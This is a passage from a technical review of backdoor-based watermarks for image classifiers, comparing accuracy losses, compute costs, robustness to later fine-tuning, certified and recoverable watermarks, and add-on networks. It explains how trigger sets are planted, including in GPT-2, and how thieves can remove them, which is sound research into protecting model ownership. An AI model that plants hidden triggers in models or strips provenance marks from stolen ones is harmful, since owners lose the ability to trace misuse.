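Three studies from 2026 tested the content design alongside methods of their own. The table gives each study's result on the dataset closest to ImageNet in image size or difficulty.

| Study | Dataset | Network | Unmarked model (%) | Content design (%) | Authors' own method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Face photographs | ResNet-34 | 52.37 | 49.99 | 51.79 |
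| Mei and colleagues | TinyImageNet | MobileViT-s | 50.15 | 49.76 | 50.01 |
| Hu and colleagues | Caltech-101 | ResNet-34 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 96.1 |

The content design reduced accuracy by 0 to 2.4 points, much closer to the ResNet-50 results than to the losses of 23 to 35 points. Hu and colleagues included Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, because its images are about as large as those in ImageNet. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet, and neither the content design nor abstract images reduced its accuracy. Evidently, large images alone don't make embedding difficult. But Caltech-101 has about a tenth as many classes as ImageNet, so it can't be used to test whether having 1,000 classes makes embedding harder.

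Earlier tests of trigger sets made little use of transformers, the type of network used in large language models. MobileViT-s combines transformer layers with ordinary image-processing layers. T2S, the method that simulates theft, lowered its accuracy by 0.14 points, less than the variation between training runs. Yang and colleagues also adapted their compression watermark to text by deleting minor words, such as articles and adjectives. They embedded it in GPT-2, a transformer language model, while fine-tuning the model to classify film reviews, and the model's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.0%. Their largest loss was 4.78 points, for a model that recognises actions in video.

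None of the three studies covers the full ImageNet dataset, and computing time is an obvious reason. Hu and colleagues repeated every configuration 20 times to get reliable averages. Training 20 ImageNet models from scratch would take about 2,000 hours per scheme on the hardware that Lukas and colleagues used. Fine-tuning copies of one finished model would be far quicker but wouldn't capture the variation between independently trained models.

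### Damage to a single class

An average loss of one point can hide the unlearning of a whole class, which Lukas and colleagues saw with both the entangled and content designs. Such damage is easy to miss on ImageNet because each class has only 50 of the 50,000 validation images. If a model classified 75% of tiger sharks correctly before embedding and none afterwards, it would lose about 38 correct answers, or 0.08 points of overall accuracy, which is less than half the sampling error. Each class contributes so little that lost classes can't explain the 27.6-point loss in the content-design tests, since the models would have had to lose about 400 classes completely.

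Checking accuracy class by class reliably reveals only large drops. With 50 test images per class, the sampling error for each class is about six points, so a fall from 75% to zero is clear, but a fall to 65% could be chance. In a model with 1,000 classes, many will show moderate drops by chance alone. It makes sense to check the classes involved in the trigger set first and to collect more test photographs of them.

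The choice of these classes may add to the risk. For the entangled design, Lukas and colleagues picked the two classes that the trained model represented most similarly, which were tiger sharks and hammerheads on ImageNet and deer and frogs on CIFAR-10. They marked the ImageNet triggers with a square of only 5 by 5 pixels, about 0.05% of the image. The rest of the picture still shows a tiger shark, so the model can easily tie the false label to the shark itself.

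The damage to a customer depends on the product. Losing one of 1,000 classes may hardly matter in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it would make a shark-monitoring system useless.

### Computing time and price

Embedding takes little compute compared with the original training. On a single Tesla P100 GPU, Lukas and colleagues trained an unmarked model from scratch in about one hour on CIFAR-10 and 100 hours on ImageNet. Embedding abstract images or one of the three single-target designs on CIFAR-10 took about 20% of the training time, or 12 minutes. The entangled design, the slowest scheme on ImageNet, took a little over 1.6% of the training time, or about 1.6 hours.

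The percentage is lower on ImageNet because the work of learning 100 triggers doesn't grow in proportion to the dataset's size. Full training took 100 times longer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but the slowest embedding took only about eight times longer than the 12 minutes it took on CIFAR-10.

Renting the processor cost $0.43 an hour at the time, so training the ImageNet model cost $43 and the slowest embedding about $0.70. Lukas and colleagues point out that better-optimised training would have been cheaper still. At these prices, saving computing time is not what makes such a classifier worth stealing, and for many commercial models the collected and labelled images are worth far more than the computing time.

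Wang and colleagues measured much longer times. Embedding the pattern-based watermark in five networks on CIFAR-10 and again on CIFAR-100 took more than 50,000 seconds in total, or about 83 minutes per model. That is longer than the hour Lukas and colleagues needed to train a CIFAR-10 model from scratch, even though the server had four Tesla V100 processors, which are newer and faster than the P100. The networks were different, and it isn't clear how many processors each job used, so the times aren't directly comparable.

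The stopping rule may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues measured the time until trigger accuracy reached 100%, so a few hard-to-learn triggers could prolong training considerably. They may also have enlarged the CIFAR images to the usual input size for networks such as AlexNet, which would mean processing about 49 times as many pixels.

Even these longer times cost little. At the P100 price, 50,000 seconds on one processor cost about $6, and four processors would cost $24 for ten models. The V100 cost more to rent, but the total would still be small next to the salary of the person running the job. The objection that fine-tuning takes too much computing power is weak for classifiers of this size.

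The cost of embedding is harder to estimate for much larger models. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $12 million for training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. If embedding took 1.6% of that, it would cost about $190,000. The share would probably be lower, since it fell sharply between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but two datasets are too few to extrapolate reliably to a model of that size.

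More elaborate embedding methods also scale less well. T2S rehearsal takes 425 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, so it would take about three hours per epoch on ImageNet if the time per image stayed the same. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, each epoch would take about 148 hours, longer than the full training of the ResNet-50. The actual time is probably in between, because networks designed for large images shrink them in the first few layers. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the method is computationally demanding and suggest fine-tuning on a small subset of the data or spreading the work over several processors.

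The altered training images that Yang and colleagues use to make their compression watermark more robust also add to the cost. If these are extra copies, each epoch has 50% more images. For a model that costs $43 to train from scratch, that would add about $21, roughly 30 times the cost of the slowest embedding by fine-tuning.

### Costs that grow with deployment

The owner also needs the training data. Lukas and colleagues gave the owner two thirds of the training set, and Mei and colleagues used all of it. A company that bought its classifier, or that had to delete customers' photographs after training, may not have that data. It could collect new images and label them with the model's predictions, as Uchida and colleagues proposed for their white-box mark, but the ImageNet tests don't cover this case.

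Some trigger designs need unmarked models to set the decision threshold. Lukas and colleagues could download 20 ImageNet classifiers. An owner with a private dataset would have to train 20 models at $43 each, for a total of $860, more than 1,000 times the price of the slowest embedding. Lukas and colleagues say that the need to train many unmarked models limits the usefulness of their procedure. Randomly drawn labels avoid this expense.

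The work also grows with the number of models. The ten CIFAR models needed ten rounds of fine-tuning, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their add-on network once for all of them. An owner who wants to trace leaks needs a separate copy for each customer, with its own trigger set. At 1.6 hours per copy, marking an ImageNet model for 100 customers would take 160 hours and cost about $69, more than the original training. That is still a modest sum, but the owner would also have 100 slightly different models to store, document and support.

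Each of these copies has different weights, so each needs its own tests, both overall and for each class. Running 50,000 test images through a classifier takes little time, but someone has to decide which differences are acceptable and repeat the fine-tuning when a copy fails. If the classifier is part of a larger product, the other components may need retesting. For a company that has already approved a model for release, this work can easily cost more than the computing.

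The owner has to account for the watermark again in every new version of the model. Including the triggers takes almost no extra work if the owner retrains the classifier from scratch, but after fine-tuning it on new photographs, the owner has to check whether the old trigger set still works and may have to embed it again.

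## How long the watermark lasts when the model is trained further

A copied classifier rarely stays unchanged. A licensed customer may fine-tune it on new photographs, and a thief may do the same to improve the copy or remove the watermark. Neither has the trigger set, so they fine-tune only on ordinary images. This is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to zero in the joint loss that embeds the watermark, so the loss no longer penalizes the model for failing to give the triggers their secret labels.

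### Why the secret labels drift

The two-input network that Jia and colleagues built shows how a watermark can disappear without any change on the main task. The network outputs class 1 if its two inputs add up to more than 1, and also whenever the second input is −1, which is the trigger. Its score belongs to a family with one free number, $c$:

$$s = R(x_1) + (1+c)\,R(x_2) - c\,R(x_2+2) + 2c - 1$$

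Setting $c = 1$ gives the original network. On ordinary inputs, $c$ cancels out and the score is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. On a trigger, the score is $x_1 + c - 1$. Every trigger gets the secret answer at $c = 1$, triggers with $x_1$ below 0.5 no longer get it at $c = 0.5$, and none do at $c = 0$. Ordinary data doesn't determine $c$, so its value depends on other influences on the weights. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, would move $c$ to about 0.17, where only about one trigger in six still works.

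Hu and colleagues prove in general that if the triggers and the ordinary images never overlap, a model can process images in a way that keeps all the useful information about ordinary ones and none about the secret labels. The proof shows that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning will produce it.

Experiments suggest that it is often close by. In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, the researchers measured how far a marked CIFAR-10 model had to move before it lost its mark, as a share of the overall size of its weights:

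$$\frac{\lVert \theta - \theta_w \rVert_2}{\lVert \theta_w \rVert_2}$$

Ordinary fine-tuning changed the marked model's weights by 14% and left it with high clean accuracy but low trigger accuracy. A 3% change in the most damaging direction was enough to have the same effect.

### Marks from scratch and marks added later

Adi and colleagues tested four kinds of later training, which differ in the layers that change and in whether the output layer starts afresh:

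| Kind of later training | Output layer at the start | Layers that change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune last layer | Kept | Output layer only |
| Fine-tune all layers | Kept | All |
| Retrain last layer | Reset to random weights | Output layer only |
| Retrain all layers | Reset to random weights | All |

The adversary in these experiments was strong, with as many training images and epochs as the owner had used. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, models watermarked while training from scratch had roughly the same trigger accuracy after all four kinds of further training. Models watermarked by fine-tuning at best matched them, and lost the most trigger accuracy on CIFAR-100 when all layers were trained and the output layer was reinitialized. Clean accuracy was almost the same for both groups, so a user of the copy would not notice which kind of watermark it had carried.

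In a second experiment, Adi and colleagues took a model trained from scratch with a watermark, fine-tuned it on 100 new abstract images to add a second one, and then trained it further on ordinary images. Accuracy on the new trigger set fell sharply, while accuracy on the original set held and even improved. This helps an owner whose thief adds a second watermark to the stolen copy, because the thief's mark is the weaker one. But an owner who adds a trigger set to a finished model also gets this weaker kind of mark.

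Adi and colleagues suggest that a model trained from scratch with the watermark stores the triggers close to its ordinary training data, but they did not test this. The starting point may also matter, because fine-tuning to embed a watermark begins with an accurate unmarked model and may not move far from it. Later training would then need only small changes to return the model to its unmarked state.

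The advantage of training from scratch has limits, though. Adi and colleagues fine-tuned their models at the small learning rate of the last training epochs, and *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* points out that many claims of resistance to fine-tuning rest on tests with small learning rates. That paper's marked models were also trained from scratch, but a deliberately strong form of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 reduced their trigger accuracy from almost 100% to 57% for the content design, 28% for noise and 19% for unrelated images.

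### Moving the model to a new task

Someone who has a copy of the model may also adapt it to different categories. Adi and colleagues tested this only on models watermarked while being trained from scratch, so their results don't show how well a watermark added by fine-tuning would survive. One of their target datasets was STL-10, which has ten classes of photographs and shares nine of them with CIFAR-10.

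| Original training | Later training | Clean accuracy on the later dataset (%) | Trigger accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 66.62 | 100 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.53 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 81.87 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 77.3 | 62 |

The 24% is stronger evidence than it looks, because eight matches out of 100 are enough to rule out chance when there are 1,000 classes. The two STL-10 results are also far above the thresholds, which are 37 matches for ten classes and 15 for 100 classes.

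Adi and colleagues got these figures by putting the original output layer back for verification, which takes access to the copy's weights. An owner with only black-box access can't do this. A model adapted to CIFAR-10 has a new output layer with ten classes, so if the secret label of a trigger is "teapot", the service can only return "frog", "truck" or one of the other eight, and the owner learns nothing. The results show how much of the mark remains inside the network, which an expert with the model file could use, but not what an owner would see through the service.

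Adi and colleagues also ask how much someone can change a model before it stops being the owner's. Their working answer is that the owner can claim it as long as it performs well on both the original test set and the trigger set, and they leave a theoretical definition to later work. A trigger accuracy of 24% or even 72% doesn't meet this standard, although chance can't explain either number.

### Eleven schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

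Lukas and colleagues ran a much broader test, in which the adversary could change or replace the copy in many ways. They counted a watermark as removed if trigger accuracy fell below the decision threshold while the copy lost no more than five percentage points of clean accuracy. The adversary knew the owner's scheme but not its settings, and each side could choose its own best settings. For methods that alter the copy's own weights, the adversary had a third of the training data.

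None of the 11 schemes survived every removal attack. The adversary was allowed to lose up to five points of accuracy, but removal lowered it by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and, on ImageNet, by three points for the entangled design and at most two for the others.

Watermarks were still harder to remove from ImageNet models. A single method removed all 11 watermarks on CIFAR-10, but removing them all on ImageNet took a combination of methods. The entangled watermark on ImageNet was the only case that withstood every method of altering the copy's weights. Training a replacement from the protected model's answers took at least 500,000 images on ImageNet, compared with about 5,000 on CIFAR-10. Lukas and colleagues put the computing cost at about $10, so getting the images is a much bigger obstacle than paying for the computing.

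They attribute the difference to the harder task and to the greater damage that removal does to an ImageNet model's accuracy. The low decision threshold on ImageNet probably contributes too, since a copy still counted as marked if it matched one of 100 abstract images, which could happen by chance.

Lukas and colleagues embedded the abstract images by fine-tuning models that were already trained. Their results are therefore little evidence about watermarks embedded while training from scratch, which Adi and colleagues had found to be more durable. An owner who embeds the watermark that way might get one that lasts somewhat longer.

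### Embedding that resists weight changes

If unmarked models lie close to the marked one, the owner can look for them during embedding and teach them the triggers too. This is the approach of *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*. It adds a worst case to the joint loss:

$$\min_\theta \left[ L(\theta, D) + \alpha \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon \lVert \theta \rVert_2} L(\theta + \delta, T) \right]$$

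$L(\theta, D)$ is the average cross-entropy on ordinary images, and $L(\theta+\delta, T)$ is the same quantity on the triggers after a change $\delta$ to the weights. The number $\epsilon$ limits the size of that change, to 2% of the size of the weights on CIFAR-10. Finding the exact worst case is infeasible for a large network, so the researchers approximate it with a single step in the direction that raises the trigger loss fastest:

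$$\delta = \epsilon \lVert \theta \rVert_2 \, \frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta, T)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L(\theta, T) \rVert_2}$$

Each training step shifts the weights by $\delta$, computes how the shifted model would have to change to relearn the triggers, and applies that correction to the original weights. If the weights have an overall size of 50, for example, $\delta$ has a size of 1, and the model must still give the secret labels after the most harmful shift of that size.

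The method works only if the triggers go through batch normalisation with the statistics of ordinary images. In a test with the content design on CIFAR-10, a watermark embedded in the ordinary way had 57% trigger accuracy after later fine-tuning. Adding only the worst-case step lowered this to 24%, adding only the normalisation change gave 58%, and adding both gave 97%. The researchers' explanation is that later fine-tuning runs on ordinary images, so a defence that uses the triggers' own statistics prepares the model for the wrong conditions.

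They tested the full method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives trigger accuracy after the strong fine-tuning, averaged over three runs:

| Trigger design | CIFAR-10, ordinary embedding (%) | CIFAR-10, worst-case embedding (%) | ImageNet subset, ordinary embedding (%) | ImageNet subset, worst-case embedding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 56.78 | 96.63 | 22.18 | 57.56 |
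| Noise | 28.38 | 66.54 | 9.54 | 33.80 |
| Unrelated images | 18.82 | 96.15 | 47.40 | 93.98 |

The improvement is large everywhere, but accuracy drops more on the larger images. Compared with ordinary embedding, clean accuracy fell by less than 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.1 to 3.0 points on the ImageNet subset. The subset has only 5,000 test images, so a one-point drop there could be partly noise, but a three-point drop probably isn't.

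The content and noise marks also faded more on the ImageNet subset than on CIFAR-10. This seems to contradict Lukas and colleagues, but they tested whether a copy fell below a threshold that is very low for 1,000 classes, while this table gives raw trigger accuracy. The subset is no larger than CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, so it can't show how the method behaves on full ImageNet.

The researchers concede that limiting weight changes is a simplification, since a real adversary can change the weights by any amount that keeps the copy accurate. They think a watermark must resist small changes before it can resist such an adversary, and the remaining losses in the table support this.

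### Certified watermarks

A watermark that survives removal attempts in experiments could still be removed by a better method later. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) offers a mathematical guarantee that trigger accuracy stays above a given level unless the weights change by more than a stated distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

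The owner trains the model on the triggers while adding random noise to its weights, so that noisy versions of the model also learn the secret labels. To verify a suspect model, the owner makes many copies of it, adds fresh noise to each copy's weights, and takes the median of their trigger accuracies. If $h_p(\theta)$ is the trigger accuracy that a share $p$ of the noisy copies fail to exceed, then for every change $\delta$ smaller than $\epsilon$,

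$$h_{50\%}(\theta + \delta) \ge h_p(\theta), \qquad p = \Phi\left(-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. With $\sigma = 1$ and a change of size 1, $p$ is $\Phi(-1)$, or about 16%. The owner ranks 10,000 noisy copies of the protected model by trigger accuracy and takes the accuracy 16% of the way up from the lowest, with a small allowance for sampling error. No change smaller than 1 can push the median trigger accuracy below this value.

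For the content design on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed trigger accuracy was 100% for weight changes of size up to 0.6, 93% at 0.8, 51% at 1.0 and 5% at 1.2. On MNIST it was 95% at 0.4 and 3% at 0.8. The network has about 11 million weights, so a change of size 1 spread evenly across them would alter each by about 0.0003.

Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much further than that. At the lowest learning rate that Bansal and colleagues tested, the CIFAR-10 weights moved by 2.85 in the first epoch, so they passed a distance of 1, where the guarantee ends, after about a third of an epoch. At ten times that rate they moved by almost 20, passing that limit after about a twentieth of an epoch.

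Bansal and colleagues argue that a much larger radius would be pointless. They looked for the most harmful change to the weights at each size and found that one of size 1.8 cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.4%, worse than guessing. But that is the worst model at this distance, and fine-tuning leads to accurate ones. An owner would want a guarantee that covers the accurate models at a distance of 3 or 20, which the certificate doesn't provide.

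More noise gives a larger radius but lowers accuracy. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.3% without noise and 86.0% at the standard setting. Increasing $\sigma$ to 1.2 raised the guarantee at distance 1 from 51% to 98% but reduced accuracy to 84.18%. The standard setting lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on MNIST and about one point on CIFAR-100.

The guarantee also requires white-box access, because the owner has to add noise to the suspect model's weights. With that access, the watermark lasted far beyond what the guarantee covers. Trigger accuracy was still 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after 50 epochs of fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate. At the higher rate, it dropped to zero on CIFAR-100.

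Black-box verification of the same models was much less successful. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned models gave the secret label on 9.4% of triggers, which is about chance, compared with 17.2% for models marked without noise. Bansal and colleagues warn that these numbers fluctuate during training, and noisy training did slightly better on MNIST and CIFAR-100. However, *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* also found the weakness under strong fine-tuning, where black-box trigger accuracy for the content design on CIFAR-10 was 27% with noisy training and 57% without it.

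### Triggers tied to ordinary classification

A third approach changes the triggers instead of the training. Wen and colleagues argue that later fine-tuning erases a watermark because it never uses the features that the watermark depends on. Each of their triggers combines two ordinary photographs, so fine-tuning on photographs should keep reinforcing the features the triggers rely on. An adversary who destroys those features should also damage the model's performance on its main task.

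Verification reportedly succeeded 100% of the time after attempts to remove the mark. The tests covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but not full ImageNet.

Using ordinary photographs as triggers isn't enough to make a watermark survive fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used rotated CIFAR-10 photographs, which share most of their features with the training images. When all of them had the same wrong label, later fine-tuning cut trigger accuracy from 95.47% to 10.13%, close to the 9.20% of an unmarked model. With random labels, it fell from 92.27% to 16.13%, while clean accuracy stayed at 90.85%. If the triggers of Wen and colleagues last longer, the reason must be how they combine photographs or that they switch off random weights during training, not just familiar features.

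Hu and colleagues also compared several schemes under the same later fine-tuning, with an adversary who had 20% of the original training data. They trained 20 marked models per scheme and set the threshold so that at most one of 20 unmarked models would exceed it. The table gives the share of fine-tuned copies that they could still identify:

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Caltech-101 (%) |
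|---|---|---|---|
| Content design | 5 | 0 | 80 |
| Abstract images | 20 | 40 | 75 |
| Entangled triggers | 60 | 100 | 75 |
| Noisy training, black-box check | 45 | 10 | 100 |
| Noisy training, white-box check | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| TOPMark | 100 | 100 | 95 |

With only 20 models per entry, a gap of one or two copies means little, but the two oldest designs are clearly weak on CIFAR. The results for abstract images are much worse than those of Adi and colleagues, probably because the later fine-tuning was harsher. TOPMark is Hu and colleagues' own method, so they had more reason to tune it than its rivals. It also needs probabilities for several classes. A 2026 scheme called the class-feature watermark stayed identifiable in every copy on all three datasets, but it lowered clean accuracy by 0.9, 2.2 and 4.4 points.

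The Caltech-101 column complicates the case for training from scratch. Those networks started from ImageNet weights, so embedding the watermark was a form of fine-tuning, yet abstract images identified 15 of 20 copies, compared with four on CIFAR-10. The datasets and networks also differ, so the comparison doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it does show that an owner can't predict whether a watermark will last from the embedding method alone.

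### Watermarks that come back

A watermark can remain in a model even after fine-tuning has lowered its trigger accuracy. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, fine-tuned watermarked models until their trigger accuracy fell, then trained them again on the owner's original training images, without any triggers. In some cases the watermark returned, with trigger accuracy as high as 100%.

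The experiments used only CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network and a small image transformer. They compared five embedding methods: that of Adi and colleagues, the entangled design, noisy training, worst-case embedding, and ROWBACK, which uses adversarial examples and spreads the mark over all layers. All five planted the triggers during the original training and lost trigger accuracy during later fine-tuning. None was consistently better than the rest.

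After the gentlest fine-tuning, retraining on the original data restored watermarks made of noise, unrelated images and adversarial examples, in every scheme and on both networks. After stronger fine-tuning, recovery was mixed, and trigger accuracy often swung between high and low. Watermarks made of unrelated images recovered most clearly. Those made of images with added text recovered least and sometimes got worse, perhaps because these images are so similar to ordinary photographs that each round of training disturbs the watermark.

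Ngo and colleagues explain the recovery by describing the loss as a landscape, with the marked model at the bottom of a valley. Gentle fine-tuning moves the model up the side, and training on the original data brings it back to roughly where it was. The two-input network could never recover this way, because ordinary inputs have no effect on $c$. Real networks evidently store the triggers and the main task less separately. Copies trained on the protected model's answers start elsewhere in the landscape, which fits the finding that the original data didn't restore their marks.

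To use this against a thief, an owner would need to fine-tune the suspect model through a service that allows it, or have a neutral party do the training. If all the triggers have the label "airplane" and trigger accuracy varies widely during training, an owner who picks the most favorable stopping point could make a model that was not stolen look stolen. The neutral party would therefore have to train several unmarked models the same way and fix the stopping point in advance.

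In most of the experiments, marks with a single shared label lasted longer than marks with several labels, especially on the transformer. Ngo and colleagues suspect that several labels take up more of the network's capacity and leave too few examples of each. But an owner needs randomly drawn labels to calculate the false-claim probability without training unmarked models, so the longer-lasting single-label marks are harder to defend as evidence.

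The same idea could help an owner whose licensed customers fine-tune the model themselves. The owner gives them some of the original training images to mix with their own. This keeps the triggers secret and the customers' data private. On the 18-layer network, mixing in these images slowed the loss of marks made of noise or unrelated images, and it helped the entangled design most. On the transformer it didn't help, and the watermark sometimes faded faster.

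## Ways to mark a model without fine-tuning all of it

The claim that data-poisoning watermarks depend on fine-tuning rests on three premises:

1. The protected model has to store the secret answers in its own weights.
2. Only gradient training on the triggers can put them there.
3. The owner has a finished model and can't afford to train it again from random weights.

An owner who accepts all three premises has to fine-tune. For each premise, researchers have built methods that don't rely on it, but most of these methods protect against fewer kinds of theft than a fine-tuned trigger set or need more access to the suspect model.

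### Adding the triggers before training ends

Owners who plan the watermark before training can prepare abstract or pattern-based triggers and mix them into the training data from the first batch. Adi and colleagues found that marks embedded this way survive later training better than marks added to a finished model. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the normal way to watermark a network. The owner trains the model on the trigger set together with a large, correctly labelled training set, without fine-tuning.

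Some owners of finished models could also afford to retrain them from scratch. At the prices Lukas and colleagues paid, training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet cost $43. The largest image models are too expensive to retrain just to add 100 triggers. *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SEER, which Meta trained on a billion unlabelled images with 512 processors, and puts the usual cloud cost of training at that scale at more than $500,000.

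### A small network beside the protected model

Wang and colleagues store the secret answers in a separate classifier, PTYNet, instead of in the protected model's weights. They train PTYNet, a ResNet-18, once on 5,000 ordinary images and 5,000 triggers so that it recognises the triggers, then add its output to the protected model's output. They don't need any of the protected model's training data, so a company can also use the method if it bought its classifier or had to delete the original photographs.

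The add-on has $t$ outputs. Of these, $t-1$ stand for secret classes and the last one stands for "ordinary image". If $p_l$ is the probability that the protected model gives to class $l$, and $a_l$ is the add-on's probability for the same class, the combined score is

$$y_l = \begin{cases} \alpha\, a_l + p_l & \text{for } l = 0, \dots, t-2 \\ p_l & \text{for all other classes} \end{cases}$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the add-on's influence. The formula leaves out the add-on's last output, so the add-on changes almost nothing when it classifies an image as ordinary with high confidence.

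Suppose the protected model gives a trigger image a probability of 0.80 for its best class and almost nothing for the secret class, while the add-on gives the secret class 0.99. With $\alpha = 1$, the secret class scores 0.99 and wins. With $\alpha = 0.75$, it scores 0.74 and loses to 0.80. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on an Inception network trained on ImageNet:

| $\alpha$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Trigger accuracy (%) |
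|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67.0 | 17.3 |
| 0.75 | 67.0 | 34.7 |
| 1.0 | 67.0 | 99.8 |
| 1.25 | 66.9 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 66.9 | 100 |

Trigger accuracy jumps between $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\alpha = 1$ because of the protected model's confidence. If the add-on is nearly certain on every trigger, Inception's answer overrides it at $\alpha = 0.75$ whenever Inception gives that answer a probability above about 0.74. The 34.7% trigger accuracy at $\alpha = 0.75$ therefore suggests that Inception was at least that confident on roughly two thirds of the triggers. At $\alpha = 1$, the combined model almost always uses the add-on's answer, since no probability can exceed 1.

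A larger $\alpha$ also magnifies the add-on's mistakes. If the add-on gives an ordinary photograph 0.95 for "ordinary image", the secret classes share the remaining 0.05. At $\alpha = 1$, this can change the answer only if the protected model's top two classes are within 0.05 of each other. If the add-on wrongly gives a secret class 0.5, it can change far more answers.

The combined scores no longer add up to 1. For a trigger at $\alpha = 1$ they add up to almost 2, which would reveal the trick if the service returned all the scores. The owner can divide every score by the total, which leaves their order unchanged.

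### Clean accuracy with the add-on

The triggers are photographs with a chosen background, because Wang and colleagues expected a whole background to survive image processing better than a small pattern. They tried three ways of choosing it. The fixed version uses the same background every time. The searched version picks one that suits the subject, such as a city street for a car. For the generated version, an image generator produces a new background for each picture from random noise. The table gives averages over the six ImageNet networks in which their fine-tuned baseline had lost 27.6 points:

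| Background | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Trigger accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 64.3 | 64.2 | 99.5 |
| Searched | 64.3 | 64.2 | 100 |
| Generated | 64.3 | 58.1 | 65.2 |

The loss of clean accuracy is negligible with fixed and searched backgrounds, but with generated backgrounds it averages 6.2 points and is 7.0 for ResNet-18. That is about six or seven times the one-point loss that Lukas and colleagues typically measured after fine-tuning a ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues nevertheless say that none of the three versions causes degradation. They blame the low trigger accuracy on poor image quality. The protected model's weights are unchanged, so the lost clean accuracy must come from the add-on, most likely because it mistakes many ordinary photographs for triggers. Leaving the weights alone therefore doesn't guarantee that customers get the same answers.

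The method did worse on CIFAR-100, with a fixed background:

| Network | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Trigger accuracy before (%) | Trigger accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 73.9 | 73.4 | 0.4 | 61.0 |
| ResNet-56 | 72.6 | 71.4 | 12.0 | 90.7 |
| MobileNet | 76.3 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 95.2 |
| Mean | 74.3 | 73.1 | 9.5 | 82.3 |

The average loss of 1.2 points is about three times the 0.39 points that Adi and colleagues lost by fine-tuning a different network on the same dataset. The add-on therefore has no clear advantage in accuracy on small images.

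A bigger concern is that an unmarked MobileNet matched 16% of the secret labels before the add-on was attached, although random guessing among 100 classes would match 1%. With 100 randomly labelled triggers, 15 matches would be enough to claim that the chance of a coincidence was below one in a trillion, so the owner would wrongly accuse the maker of this model. The shared background probably pushes the model towards a few classes, some of which happen to be secret labels. An owner using this design would have to set the threshold by testing unmarked models.

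The add-on worked well with newer and larger networks. Wang and colleagues attached it to four sizes of MPViT, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. Clean accuracy ranged from 75.8% to 81.0%, and the add-on changed it by at most 0.1 points. Trigger accuracy was 100% for all four. They also attached it to VGGVox, which identifies speakers from recordings, after adding a layer that converts audio into the shape of an image. Accuracy stayed at 84.2%, and the model gave the secret answer for 92% of the triggers.

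The tests on commercial services are weaker than they sound, partly because Wang and colleagues never marked any of the commercial models. They sent 500 ImageNet images and 500 triggers to each of Amazon Rekognition, Google's Cloud Vision and Chooch. They couldn't join the add-on to these models, so they ran it separately and compared its confidence with that of the services. The add-on's confidence was about 0% for ordinary images and about 100% for triggers, while the services' ranged from about 20% to 90%. They calculated that always choosing the more confident answer would preserve accuracy and detect every trigger, but this rule differs from the weighted sum they used elsewhere.

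### The cost of an add-on

An owner with many models saves the most time. Wang and colleagues marked their ten CIFAR models in less than 1,000 seconds, compared with more than 50,000 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning models of this size takes little compute anyway, so the owner benefits more from not having to repeat it for each new model.

Avoiding fine-tuning saves computation, but some of it returns every time someone uses the model, because each image now passes through two networks. Wang and colleagues recommend an add-on that is smaller than the protected model, but they also used a ResNet-18 to protect SqueezeNet, which has roughly one-ninth as many weights. In a phone app, the extra computation per image could matter more than an hour of fine-tuning.

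### What happens to the add-on in a stolen copy

Wang and colleagues tested copies that had been fine-tuned, pruned or fed processed images. After later fine-tuning on ImageNet, triggers with searched backgrounds still worked more than 94% of the time on five networks and about 60% of the time on Inception. Fixed and generated backgrounds did worse. When five of the networks were transferred to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, trigger accuracy stayed at 100% for fixed and searched backgrounds but fell to between 14% and 41% for generated ones. The 100% is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because this kind of transfer retrains only the last layer and probably left the add-on unchanged.

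The results for image processing were mixed. On ResNet-18, trigger accuracy was 85.6% after the triggers were rotated by up to 20 degrees, compared with less than 14.3% for the content design. After the images were rescaled, it was 40.6%, compared with 91.3% for the content design. Wang and colleagues suggest that rescaling enlarges the content design's visible pattern and makes it easier to recognise. They expect training the add-on with rotated and rescaled images to help.

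None of these tests covers a thief who removes the add-on. Wang and colleagues assume that the thief has the copy's weights. Such a thief could remove the add-on and keep a complete model with no trace of the watermark. Gu and colleagues had pointed out that a backdoor attacker can't simply add a second network when the customer fixes the architecture. An owner can add one, but anyone who steals the files can then change the architecture. The signature circuit of Ngo and colleagues has the same weakness.

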